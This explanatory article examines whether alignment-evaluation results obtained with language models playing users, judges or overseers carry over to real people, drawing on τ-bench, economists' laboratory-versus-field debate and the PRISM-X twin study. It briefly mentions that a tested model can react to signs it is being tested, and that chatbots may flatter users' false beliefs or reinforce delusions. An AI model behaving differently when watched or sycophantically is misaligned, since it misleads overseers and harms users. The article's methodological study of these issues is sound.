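# How far results from simulated humans carry over to real people in alignment evaluation

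## What simulated humans stand in for

A simulated human is a language model that plays the part of a person in a test of an AI system. Many tests need someone to talk with the system, such as a customer with a complaint or a patient with a worry. Recruiting people takes time and money, so testers often use a second language model instead and treat the result as evidence of how the system would behave with people. Carry-over is the degree to which such a result holds for a specific group of real people in a specific setting. It is important in alignment evaluation, which tests whether AI systems act as people intend and without harming them, because some of those harms arise through conversation with a user.

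### One evaluation, from prompt to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. The agent acts as a customer service representative in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, it talks to a customer played by another language model, reads and changes records in a database of invented orders or bookings, and must follow a written company policy.

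One retail task starts with a persona prompt, a short description of the person the simulating model should play. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The prompt also describes her mood and manner: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

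In the original version, GPT-4 wrote Mei's messages. The agent cannot see the persona prompt, so it has to learn what she wants by talking to her. The simulated user cannot see what the agent does in the database. A customer may return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent cannot grant both requests. It should tell her the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, and process the return of the bottle.

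When the simulated user has nothing left to ask, it writes a stop marker. A program then checks whether the database matches the single end state that the task's writers marked as correct, and whether the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The task scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The reported score is the average over tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, got about 61% on retail and 35% on airline.

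People wrote and checked the tasks, but nobody took part as a customer. The writers also reworded each prompt until only one outcome remained possible, because otherwise a program could not do the scoring. That makes Mei Davis a customer with unusually settled wishes. (A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated user can operate tools as well, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.)

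### Four roles

Mei Davis is a simulated user, a language model that plays the person talking to the tested model. Most simulated users are general-purpose models given a short instruction. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives a typical instruction, which contains the line "You are role-playing as a human USER" and describes what the user wants.

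*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, including psychosis and depression, with six things a user might seek from a chatbot, such as validation of a harmful belief. Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots for up to ten turns and was instructed to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. Because these simulated users stand in for both patients and attackers, the scores show what can go wrong under pressure, not the rate at which real patients come to harm.

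A simulated judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a human rater. Weilnhammer and colleagues used one to score the chatbots from 1 to 10 on behaviors such as encouraging dependence. The same model can also act as both the user and the judge. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had language models act as the τ-bench customer and fill in the survey that human customers completed after the conversation.

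Social scientists use language models as respondents, which doesn't require a model under test. The researcher gives the model an age, a level of education and other background facts, describes one condition of an experiment, and asks how such a person would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and a variant called the "digital twin", in which the prompt contains one real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts. The economist Steve Bickley recounts a large trial in which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the outcomes of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Evaluators borrow the approach to estimate how an AI system's output would affect people's beliefs or choices.

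The last role is the overseer. Some alignment research concerns methods that would let a person supervise an AI system more capable than they are. In a debate, for example, two strong models argue for opposite answers and the overseer decides between them. Researchers often use a weaker language model as the overseer. Its task resembles a judge's, but evaluators use a judge to get accurate ratings, while the overseer is part of what they are testing, which is whether the method helps somebody with limited knowledge reach the right answer. A model whose weaknesses differ from a person's could make a poor method look good, or a good one look poor.

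### Why evaluators use them

The most obvious reason to use simulated humans is to save money. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with a chatbot's help, paid each participant $5 for about 25 minutes. Those payments add up if a developer wants to rerun a test on every new version of a model. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to collect 495 conversations, three for each of 165 τ-bench tasks. Running 31 simulators through the same tasks once produces 5,115 conversations and requires no recruiting.

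Simulation is also quick. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and the rest another, then compares what they do. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* says that running such a test on a model promises results "in hours instead of weeks", but argues that the substitution rests on assumptions nobody can verify for a new treatment.

Then there is repetition. A person who has returned the water bottle once cannot come to the conversation fresh a second time, whereas a simulated user can start over as often as the evaluator likes. Yao and colleagues built a measure on this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

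pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks.

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^2, the chance that two of those attempts picked at random both succeeded, is 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o's retail score fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. That drop matters to a company with millions of customers. Measuring it with real people would require eight different people to play each customer, such as Mei Davis, and the differences between those people would mix with the agent's own unreliability.

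The best reason to use simulated humans is that some tests would harm real participants. For example, it would be wrong to send a person in a manic episode to an untested chatbot to see whether it encourages the mania. *SimAI* (2026), which builds simulated users from psychological models, lists reinforcing delusions and responding inadequately to suicidal intent as risks that are difficult to study repeatedly with real users. Developers have adopted the practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of its models, has a section on mental health benchmarks with adversarial user simulations. However, these evaluations are also the hardest to check against real people, because doing so would risk the same harm.

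### Treatment effects and validity

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot that readily agrees with its users keeps them from correcting their mistakes. She finds 200 people who hold the same false belief about a medicine and randomly assigns 100 to an agreeable version of the chatbot and 100 to a candid one. Afterwards, 70 people in the agreeable group still hold the belief, compared with 50 in the candid group. The treatment effect is the difference in an outcome caused by giving people one condition rather than another, which is 20 percentage points in this example.

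Internal validity is whether the chatbot caused the 20-point difference. Because people were assigned a chatbot at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so the evaluator can attribute the difference to the chatbot, allowing for chance. If people had picked their own version, the stubborn ones might have picked the agreeable one, and their stubbornness could have caused the difference. External validity, which economists also call generalizability, is whether the result holds for other people, settings, treatments or outcomes. The difference might be smaller among nurses, or grow over months of use.

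If 200 simulated users replace the 200 people, random assignment is just as easy, and the experiment can have good internal validity, provided the chatbot's manner does not also change what sort of person the simulated user seems to be. The evaluator then knows how agreeable chatbots affect language models playing patients. Whether they affect real patients the same way is a question of external validity, and an unusually demanding one, because the result must carry over from language models to people, not just from one group of people to another.

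A single τ-bench score is an average rather than a treatment effect. Comparing two agents' scores on the same tasks with the same simulated user does give a treatment effect, because the agent is then the treatment.

### The simulator gap and the participant gap

"Real people" covers two groups. Paid participants are recruited, know they are in a study, and often play an assigned role. Natural users use an AI system for their own purposes, outside any study. There are therefore two gaps between simulated users and the natural users they stand in for. The simulator gap is between simulated users and paid participants, and the participant gap is between paid participants and natural users.

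Most validation studies measure only the simulator gap. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, showed each of them four τ-bench task instructions and asked them to complete every request. Zhou and colleagues likewise had participants role-play the customer described in the instruction. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), participants drew a task at random and had to follow its requirements strictly, although they could ask for another if it seemed unrealistic. This design holds the task and the agent fixed, so any difference in the results should come from the user. But it also means that participants work from the same script as the simulator, and the situation in that script isn't their own. A person playing Mei Davis does not have the water bottle or the debt described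 in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues list the role-playing among their study's limitations.

Studies in which participants play themselves are closer to ordinary use, but researchers still set the conditions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had 1,510 paid participants consult a chatbot about decisions chosen for the experiment, with a four-minute limit on each conversation. Because 87% of the conversations ended early, few participants seem to have needed more time. Still, a four-minute conversation is unlike the situation of someone who is deciding whether to leave a job and can come back to the chatbot every night for a month.

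A result can hold across one gap but not the other. In a hypothetical example, a thorough customer service agent explains every option and asks the customer to confirm each step, while a quick agent does the obvious thing and sometimes gets it wrong.

| Who plays the customer | Thorough agent succeeds | Quick agent succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 75% | 65% | +10 points |
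| Paid participants | 70% | 61% | +9 points |
| Natural users | 48% | 58% | −10 points |

The simulated users read every explanation and answer every question. The paid participants do much the same because they are there to finish the task. A validation study comparing the two groups would correctly show that the simulation predicted the human result to within a point. But natural customers have other things to do, and many leave halfway through the third confirmation, so the agent that performed better in the study performs worse in the shop. Recruiting more paid participants would not have revealed this, because they share the simulated users' willingness to finish the conversation.

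An agent may fail at the simulator gap by doing well with a simulated user's complete sentences but badly with people who type three words at a time. A study with paid participants will probably reveal this failure, because people type that way whether or not they are paid.

Some checks measure neither gap. Clinicians who read exchanges from the simulated patients of Weilnhammer and colleagues rated most of them as plausible or genuine. These ratings suggest that the messages read like a patient's, but a real patient might have written something different at that point in the conversation. *SimAI* recommends testing its safety findings against expert role-play and then, where ethics permit, against data from natural interactions, which would address the two gaps one at a time.

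The best-known public source of data on natural users is WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected it by offering free access to chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and released. The first full release holds about a million conversations from some 200,000 internet addresses, in 68 languages, gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. These people brought their own purposes, and in a sample of the English conversations, more than 60% were for help with writing. They don't represent the general public, because they had found a free service on a site for machine learning developers and had consented to the recording. A later and larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of traffic late in the period and excluded everything from September 2024 on to avoid most of the activity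 that was not conversation.

Unlike most validation studies, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) takes its real users from WildChat. Its comparison therefore spans two gaps at once, the one between simulated users and paid participants and the one between paid participants and natural users. If simulated and natural users differ, the comparison can't show how much paid participants would also have differed from natural users. WildChat also contains no persona prompts or correct end states, so nobody can run the Mei Davis check on it. Its records show what people typed, but only sometimes whether they got what they wanted.

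## What economists found about laboratory results in the field

Economists have argued for two decades about a version of the participant gap. Experimental economists bring people, usually students, into a laboratory, give them money and a set of rules, and record what they do. Critics ask whether the same people would act that way in a shop, a workplace or a market.

Much of the argument concerns games that measure social preferences, meaning how much people care about fairness and what others receive. In the dictator game, one player gets some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of players give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. In the gift exchange game, a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Sellers usually reward a generous price with better quality, even though it costs them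 more and nothing obliges them to do so. If people were this generous everywhere, economists would have to rethink how wages and prices work.

### A model of money and conscience

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, gave a reason to expect less generosity in many markets. They assume that a person choosing an action cares about money and also about doing the right thing:

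U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

U is the person's utility, which she tries to maximize, and a is the action she chooses. The stakes, v, are the amount of money involved. W is the action's value to her through its effect on her wealth. M is its moral payoff, which is negative for an action she thinks is wrong. The variable n is the strength of the social norm or law against the action, and s is scrutiny, or how closely others watch and judge her. M and W can differ between people.

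When a choice has no moral side, such as picking between a stock fund and a bond fund, M drops out and the person maximizes her wealth. When people frown on the most profitable action, she gives up some profit, and more if the norm is stronger or the scrutiny closer. Higher stakes usually make her favor wealth. Levitt and List don't claim that this always happens, because the stakes, v, also affect M. For example, people forgive shoplifting more readily than embezzling millions.

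In an invented example, a dictator has v dollars and gives away g. Her wealth payoff is W = v − g, and her moral payoff is M = s·k·ln(g), where s is scrutiny and k is the strength of the norm in favor of sharing. Giving one more dollar lowers W by 1 and raises M by about sk/g. That gain shrinks as g grows, so she stops where sk/g = 1, or g = sk. If sk is 3, she gives $3, which is 30% of a $10 stake but only 3% of a $100 stake. If scrutiny falls by half, she gives $1.50.

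An economist who saw only the $10 game might report that this woman gives away 30% of her money. With $100, she would give away only 3%, even though her preferences hadn't changed.

The example is extreme because v has no effect on her conscience. If M were s·k·v·ln(g) instead, she would give the same share at every stake. Real players seem to fall in between. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which raising the stake from $10 to $100 lowered the median offer from 40% to 20%, so the gift rose from $4 to $20. Another experiment found no perceptible difference in offers between stakes of $10 and $40.

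### The evidence for a gap

To conclude from their model that laboratory results mislead, Levitt and List also have to show that scrutiny, context, stakes and the choice of participants change behavior, and that laboratories differ from ordinary life in these respects.

Levitt and List offer the most evidence on the effects of scrutiny. In a dictator game run by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, 22 of 48 players (46%) gave at least $3 of their $10. When the procedure kept the experimenter from learning who gave what, 12 of 77 (16%) did. In another study, showing a pair of eyes on the computer screen raised the share of players who gave anything from 55% to 88%. Levitt and List acknowledge two other experiments that cast doubt on Hoffman's result.

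Context matters too, and the experimenter controls only part of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, and they behave very differently depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. But players also bring their own experiences, which the experimenter can't choose. Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the same few games to 15 small-scale societies, including the Orma. In one game, players pay into a common fund. The Orma recognized it as the *harambee*, a collection that their households make for a new school or road, and gave generously.

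Laboratory experiments also limit what people can do and for how long. When players in the dictator game can take money from the stranger as well as give it, they give little. In a real job, workers who received a "gift" of extra pay worked harder than others for the first few hours, but no harder over the following days.

The evidence on how the selection of participants affects results is mixed. Volunteers may be unusually keen to please a researcher, which would inflate generosity in the laboratory, but in one comparison students who had volunteered gave less than students asked to take part during class. In another, Costa Rican chief executives were more trusting and trustworthy than Costa Rican students.

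List's experiment with sports-card dealers, published in 2006, comes closest to testing the whole argument. He first asked experienced dealers to play the gift exchange game in a laboratory, and they rewarded high offers with high quality, as students do. He then had them sell actual baseball cards in the laboratory, where a card's condition affects its value but is hard for an untrained buyer to judge. The dealers still gave better cards to buyers who offered more. Finally, List sent buyers to dealers on the floor of a card show without telling the dealers they were in an experiment. There, buyers who paid more got little extra quality unless they could have the card graded and might come back.

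The same dealers behaved differently in the laboratory and at the show, so their characters can't explain much of the difference. Scrutiny is a plausible explanation, but moving to the show floor also changed other things. Some dealers who had declined to take part in the laboratory later unknowingly sold to List's buyers. They were less generous at the show than the dealers who had agreed to take part, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

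Levitt and List argue that a theory of how the laboratory and the field differ lets a researcher predict the direction of the error in laboratory results. They don't think that laboratories always exaggerate generosity, since people may behave even better in front of their own children or on television than in an experiment.

### The replies

The best-known reply came from the economist Colin Camerer, who reanalyzed List's data on the card dealers and disputed how clearly they show a difference between behavior in the laboratory and in the market. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) summarize his broader argument in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. On what Camerer calls the policy view, an experiment should forecast what will happen in a particular place, so the laboratory needs to resemble that place. On the science view, researchers are testing a general principle and don't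 need to ask whether the result holds in any one market. He added that experimenters can change almost everything about a laboratory except the fact that they are watching, and that he knew of no evidence that results fail to carry over when an experiment is built to mirror a specific setting.

Kessler and Vesterlund accept much of this but reject the exemption for science, arguing that a general principle of behavior should also hold outside the laboratory. Alignment evaluators can rarely claim the exemption anyway, because a developer who tests a chatbot before release wants to know how it will behave with its users.

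Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, questioned whether field data deserve more trust in the first place. They write an outcome as a function of everything that affects it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

Y might be a worker's effort, X₁ the wage, and the other Xs everything else that affects effort, from the rules of the market to the worker's character. An experiment changes X₁ and holds the rest fixed. The size of the effect is the same whatever the other Xs are only if X₁ makes a separate contribution, so that Y = φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, Xₙ). If a raise increases effort only where workers trust the firm, this condition fails and a raise has no single effect. An extra dollar has the same effect at every wage only if φ is also a straight line.

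A field experiment needs these conditions as much as a laboratory experiment does. List's study shows how dealers behave at a card show. Someone studying hospital nurses has no obvious reason to prefer evidence from card dealers to evidence from students, unless she has a theory about which group is more like nurses in the ways that matter.

Falk and Heckman also answer some of the specific worries. Participants still reciprocated in a gift exchange experiment that paid them the equivalent of three months' income. People outside laboratories often know that others are watching them. Field experiments have selection problems of their own, because people drop out or don't follow the treatment they were assigned. These answers show that none of the problems is unique to laboratories, but not how large the problems are in any given case.

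### Direction and size

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute was about the wrong question. A quantitative result gives the size of an effect, while a qualitative result gives only its direction. For the size to carry over, Falk and Heckman's conditions must hold. The direction carries over under much weaker conditions. Y must keep moving the same way as X₁ increases, and no other difference between laboratory and field may reverse the effect.

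The invented dictator meets this weaker standard. Less scrutiny makes her give less whether she has $10 or $100, so an experiment at either stake would correctly predict the direction of the effect at the other, although it would be badly wrong about the share she gives there. Levitt and List wrote elsewhere that qualitative laboratory findings probably carry over even when the magnitudes don't, so the two camps hardly disagree on this narrower question.

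Sometimes, though, an effect found in the laboratory reverses in the field. In an all-pay charity auction, every bidder pays what they bid, including the losers. Theory and laboratory experiments both suggested that these auctions raise more money than other fundraising methods. In field studies they raised less, because many potential donors chose not to bid at all. Researchers had assumed in the laboratory that everyone would take part. The thorough customer service agent failed in the same way, since it looked better until customers could leave.

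Another case compares two ways of selling a single item. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, while in a sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret offer. Laboratory studies found that sealed bids earned the seller more, but a field study found the reverse. The Dutch auction price fell by about 1 or 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, but by roughly 5% a day in the field. When later experimenters varied the speed in a laboratory, sealed bids earned more than the Dutch auction when its price fell quickly, and less when it fell slowly.

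Kessler and Vesterlund attribute such reversals to the experimenters' assumptions rather than to laboratories as such, and the auction results on clock speed support them. But laboratory results could still have misled a seller who had to choose an auction format before anyone had tested different clock speeds.

Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) reply to their critics in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that the original complaint was always about levels and precise estimates, and that laboratories are well suited to finding the direction of an effect. By their definition, a researcher generalizes when a result changes her beliefs about a case she didn't test. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a higher sales tax would raise revenue in cities where the average income is $30,000. She tries the tax in cities with average incomes of $20,000 and $35,000, and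 revenue rises in both. If she now puts the chance at 60% for the untested cities, she has generalized.

How widely a researcher should generalize a result depends on how smoothly she thinks effects vary across settings. A cautious researcher applies a result only to settings very similar to the one she studied. Al-Ubaydli and List argue that this favors field experiments, because a result from a real market would then apply to other real markets, while a laboratory result would apply only to other artificial settings.

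Daniel Rondeau and John List tested whether announcing a large gift from a lead donor encourages others to give. Their laboratory experiment found little sign that it does, but announcing such a gift worked well in a mailing to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada. Some laboratory findings do carry over easily. In Vernon Smith's laboratory auctions from the 1960s, prices settled close to those that textbook theory predicts, and List later found the same tendency among traders in an actual market, where no moral concerns were in play.

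One weakness of the argument from closeness is that nobody has a way to measure how close a laboratory is to a market. The two differ in many ways at once. Camerer, Falk and Heckman doubt that these differences have large effects, but only comparisons of laboratory and market results can settle that.

### The same people in both places

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) is an unusually thorough comparison of behaviour in laboratory games and in the field. In London, 363 people played seven games in a laboratory, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public good games. On another day, as each person left the laboratory, a research assistant waiting outside asked them to carry boxes, lend a phone, or give to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research fund. The request depended on the week.

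If the games measure generosity, people who are generous in them should also be more helpful at the door. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behavior outside, counting a combined measure of the three requests for money. Only one was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. Decisions within the games were mostly correlated with each other, so the games did measure something consistent about people, but it had little to do with how they behaved outside.

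The individual comparisons were small, however. Each person faced only one of the five situations, so each situation had between 44 and 73 people. With 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker ones. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that in the version Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez later published, one correlation in 40 was significant, and none was after correction for the number of tests.

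The published version, *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023), also pooled earlier studies, which gives a better idea of how strongly behavior in the laboratory typically correlates with behavior outside it. In those studies, 39.7% of the correlations were significant and the average was 0.14, which means that laboratory behavior accounts for about 2% of the variation in behavior outside the laboratory.

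Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to improve on that figure by making the game more like the field. They ran three connected experiments with 440 people. A few days after a session in the laboratory, participants crossed a university square where an assistant was collecting for a charity. Each version of the dictator game added one more feature of that encounter:

| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
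|---|---|
| Standard game, with another participant as recipient | 0.21 |
| A charity as recipient | about 0.18 |
| A charity, and money that the player earned | about 0.58 |
| A charity, earned money and a collector at the door | 0.65 |

Almost all of the improvement in the correlation came when players had to earn the money by typing sequences of characters into a computer. The collector at the door added 0.07, which could have been chance. Participants knew throughout the laboratory session that they were in a study, so scrutiny did not prevent a strong correlation in this case.

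Wang and Navarro-Martinez's added features made the game a good predictor of who would give coins to a charity collector, but not a better measure of generosity in general. When the same people received an email about volunteering a few weeks later, the features didn't help the game predict who would show interest. These studies also concern differences between individuals. A laboratory experiment could predict poorly who gives and still correctly predict whether a new appeal raises donations on average.

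### What List asks experimenters to report

In *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?*, List later proposed that researchers routinely report on four conditions that bear on whether a result generalizes. Selection covers how participants came to be in the study and how they compare with the people of interest. Attrition covers who dropped out or failed to follow the assigned treatment. Naturalness is how closely the task, setting and time frame resemble ordinary life. Scaling is whether the effect would hold if many more people received the treatment.

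His newest account, List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, revises the 2007 model. A person now puts a weight ψ on the moral payoff M and 1 − ψ on the market payoff π:

U = (1 − ψ)·π + ψ·M

Knowing that a researcher is watching raises ψ. It also means that the researcher had to ask for consent, so people could decline. They tend to join when they expect to benefit from the treatment or have little else to do with their time, and paying them more brings in some of the others. List uses these ideas to sort experiments into four designs, according to which gaps separate them from an ordinary market:

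| Design | Participants | Setting | Do they know? | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Usually students | Constructed | Yes | Population, environment, scrutiny, participation |
| Artefactual field | People from the market of interest | Constructed | Yes | Environment, scrutiny, participation |
| Framed field | People from the market of interest | Natural | Yes | Scrutiny, participation |
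| Natural field | People from the market of interest | Natural | No | None, within that market |

The total difference between a laboratory estimate and the effect in the market is then the sum of the four gaps. This is a simplification, because the gaps can affect one another. If students react to scrutiny more strongly than dealers do, for example, the size of the scrutiny gap depends on whether a researcher changes the participants or the scrutiny first. Even a natural field experiment measures the effect only in the market where it was run. As List says, a retailer that tests a price on customers in Atlanta in 2026 still has work to do before it knows how customers in Phoenix will respond in 2030.

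List also reviews an analysis of 86 large replication and comparison projects, which found that results varied more with study design and method of analysis than with population. Allowing for all three roughly doubled the uncertainty around a typical estimate. An evaluator who recruits participants from ten countries but gives them all the same artificial task may therefore be varying the factor that matters less.

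List criticized laboratory experiments early on, but he now argues that economists are giving up on them too quickly. Researchers can control conditions in a laboratory that they can't control in a market, so the two methods complement each other.

### Where the analogy with simulated users breaks

The economists in this debate all compare people in the laboratory with people outside it. Falk and Heckman defend laboratory data on the grounds that participants "experience real emotions, and take decisions with real economic consequences". This defense doesn't apply to simulated users. The theory describes an agent that weighs money against conscience, whereas a language model playing a customer produces text that resembles what a customer might write.

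Falk and Heckman's function still applies when simulated users replace people, because it describes how causes combine and doesn't depend on any assumption about minds. Y can be how often a chatbot misleads its user, X₁ the version of the chatbot, and another X whether the user is a person or a language model. If the kind of user shifts Y by the same amount for every version, the difference between two versions is the same size for people as for simulated users. If the kind of user changes the size of that difference but doesn't reverse it, the version that misleads simulated users more often also misleads people more often.

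Evaluators need a new justification for expecting the direction of an effect to usually carry over from simulated users to real people. Kessler and Vesterlund expect it to carry over from the laboratory to the field because the same principles of behavior govern a person in both. A simulated user follows those principles only to the extent that its training and prompt reproduce them, and evaluators have to check this for each kind of behavior.

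Stakes show the problem most clearly, because a simulated user has no wealth and so nothing corresponds to W. Writing "$100" in its prompt doesn't change what it stands to gain. The model may still respond correctly if its training text describes how people behave with larger sums. But suppose a simulated dictator gives 30% whatever the stake. At $10 it gives $3, exactly as the invented dictator does, so a validation study that used only the $10 game would find a perfect match. At $100 it gives $30, ten times as much as the invented dictator. If it also ignores who is watching, it will miss the effect of scrutiny.

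The premise about selection partly holds for simulated users, since evaluators still need to know which people a simulator represents. But List's account of who joins a study no longer applies, because a simulated user can't decline, lose interest or choose to do something else. Selection happens earlier and depends on whose writing entered the training data and how the developer then trained the model.

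Of Levitt and List's claims, the one about context needs the least change to apply to simulated users, because a language model's output depends on the wording of its prompt. Like the Orma, simulated users also bring in associations that the experimenter didn't choose. But simulated users' associations come from text, so an evaluator can't assume that they match a real patient's or customer's experience.

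Scrutiny changes the most when simulated users replace human participants. Human participants want an observer to think well of them. A simulated user may be just as polite and cooperative, but probably because its developers trained it to be helpful. Telling it that nobody is watching won't necessarily make it behave like a person who believes that. The tested model can also react to signs that it is being tested, a complication that doesn't arise in a study of card dealers.

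For evaluators who use simulated people, the most serious loss is the ability to predict errors. Levitt and List argued that a laboratory number is better than none if a theory can be used to predict the likely direction and rough size of its error. They predicted the error for generosity from a theory of what people want. That theory can't be used to predict the error for a simulated user, so evaluators have to learn its direction by running the same test with people.

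## Averages, rankings, effects and individual responses carry over separately

Simulated users usually reproduce only part of the result that real people give on the same test. They may rank three chatbots correctly but give each the wrong score, or match a country's average opinion while getting most of its citizens' individual opinions wrong. An evaluator therefore has to decide which part of a result she needs before checking whether it carries over.

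### Six things that may carry over

Suppose she measures how often chatbots agree with a user's false belief. From a test with simulated users, she could draw six different conclusions about people:

| What may carry over | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Level | The rate for one chatbot, such as agreeing in 20% of conversations |
| Ranking | The order of the chatbots, from least to most agreeable |
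| Effect | The difference a change makes, such as new training that lowers the rate by 10 points |
| Group difference | How far the level or the effect differs between groups, such as older and younger users |
| Individual response | What one particular person says, chooses or prefers |
| Course of a conversation | How each side's messages change in response to the other's |

All six conclusions would carry over if simulated users matched every person exactly. No simulation does, and its errors can make one conclusion wrong while leaving another correct. The invented rates below illustrate this.

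| Who talks to the chatbot | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| Simulator 1 | 30% | 40% | 44% |
| Simulator 2 | 10% | 40% | 52% |
| Simulator 3 | 12% | 22% | 20% |

Simulator 1 puts every rate 20 points too high, so its levels can't be taken as human rates, but its ranking and effects are exactly right. Simulator 2 gets the ranking right but triples every difference. Simulator 3 is never more than 4 points from the human rate, which makes it look the most realistic, but it is the only one that would lead a developer to pick the wrong chatbot out of B and C.

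Write h(A) for chatbot A's rate with people and s(A) for its rate with simulated users. The error in the estimated effect of replacing A with B is

[s(B) − s(A)] − [h(B) − h(A)] = [s(B) − h(B)] − [s(A) − h(A)].

The right-hand side is the error in B's level minus the error in A's level, so equal errors cancel. User drift, in which the simulated user's apparent character changes along with the chatbot, may make the errors unequal.

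An evaluator who picks the simulator that best predicts individual responses can end up with one that gets the average wrong. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and the simulator has no other information about them. If it answers yes for everyone, it is right about 60% of individuals but puts the average at 100%. Answering yes at random 60% of the time would give the right average, but would be correct for only about 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

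### PRISM-X: four chatbots, 530 people and their twins

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a twin experiment that tests several of these conclusions at once. A twin experiment runs the same protocol with real people and with simulated counterparts. The real people were 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. The participants were paid, but they spoke as themselves and largely chose what to talk about.

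Each person talked with four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model. The second was the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had also learned a small set of numbers representing each user's own tastes. The fourth had no extra training, but its instructions described the user. Participants did this once each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing, and ranked the four conversations each time. They preferred both of the further-trained models to the standard one, and liked the chatbot with the user description least.

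Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details, their description of their values and their statement of how an AI should behave. In the Sim-Judgement condition, GPT-4o read and ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the Sim-Dynamic condition, it received only the instruction for the topic, held its own conversations with the four chatbots and ranked those. Sim-Dynamic is harder and closer to how evaluators normally use simulated users.

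To compare the overall rankings, Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each chatbot a positive number called its worth. The chance that a chatbot comes first is its worth divided by the sum of all four worths. The chance that another then comes second is its worth divided by the sum of the remaining three, and so on. They correlated the worths from simulated rankings with those from human rankings.

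Kirk and colleagues measured individual agreement with Kendall's τ. Four chatbots form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by six. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones average 0. People are not perfectly consistent, so they also compared each person's ranking with the order implied by the scores that person gave the same conversations.

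| Who ranks the chatbots | Correlation of worths with people's | Average τ with the person's ranking | Names the person's favorite | First-placed chatbot ranked best | Last-placed chatbot ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, from their own scores | – | 0.57 | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Sim-Judgement | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Sim-Dynamic | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |

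(The last two columns describe people's explicit rankings in the first row. Pure chance would give 25% in each of the last three columns.)

The simulation matched the overall human ranking very closely. Sim-Dynamic put all four chatbots in the same order as people did, and Sim-Judgement swapped only the top two, which people's rankings could not reliably separate. However, a correlation across four chatbots rests on only four data points, too few to support a claim about rankings in general.

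Sim-Dynamic predicted individuals' rankings poorly. Its τ of 0.11 means that it ordered about 56% of pairs as the person did, compared with 50% by chance. People agreed with themselves on about 79% of pairs. After the opening message alone, participants chose the personalized model in 31.8% of trials, so always guessing that model would have predicted those early choices about as often as Sim-Dynamic predicted people's final favorites. Part of the shortfall may come from the design, because Sim-Dynamic ranked different conversations from the ones the person had, but Sim-Judgement read the same conversations and still reached a τ of only 0.22.

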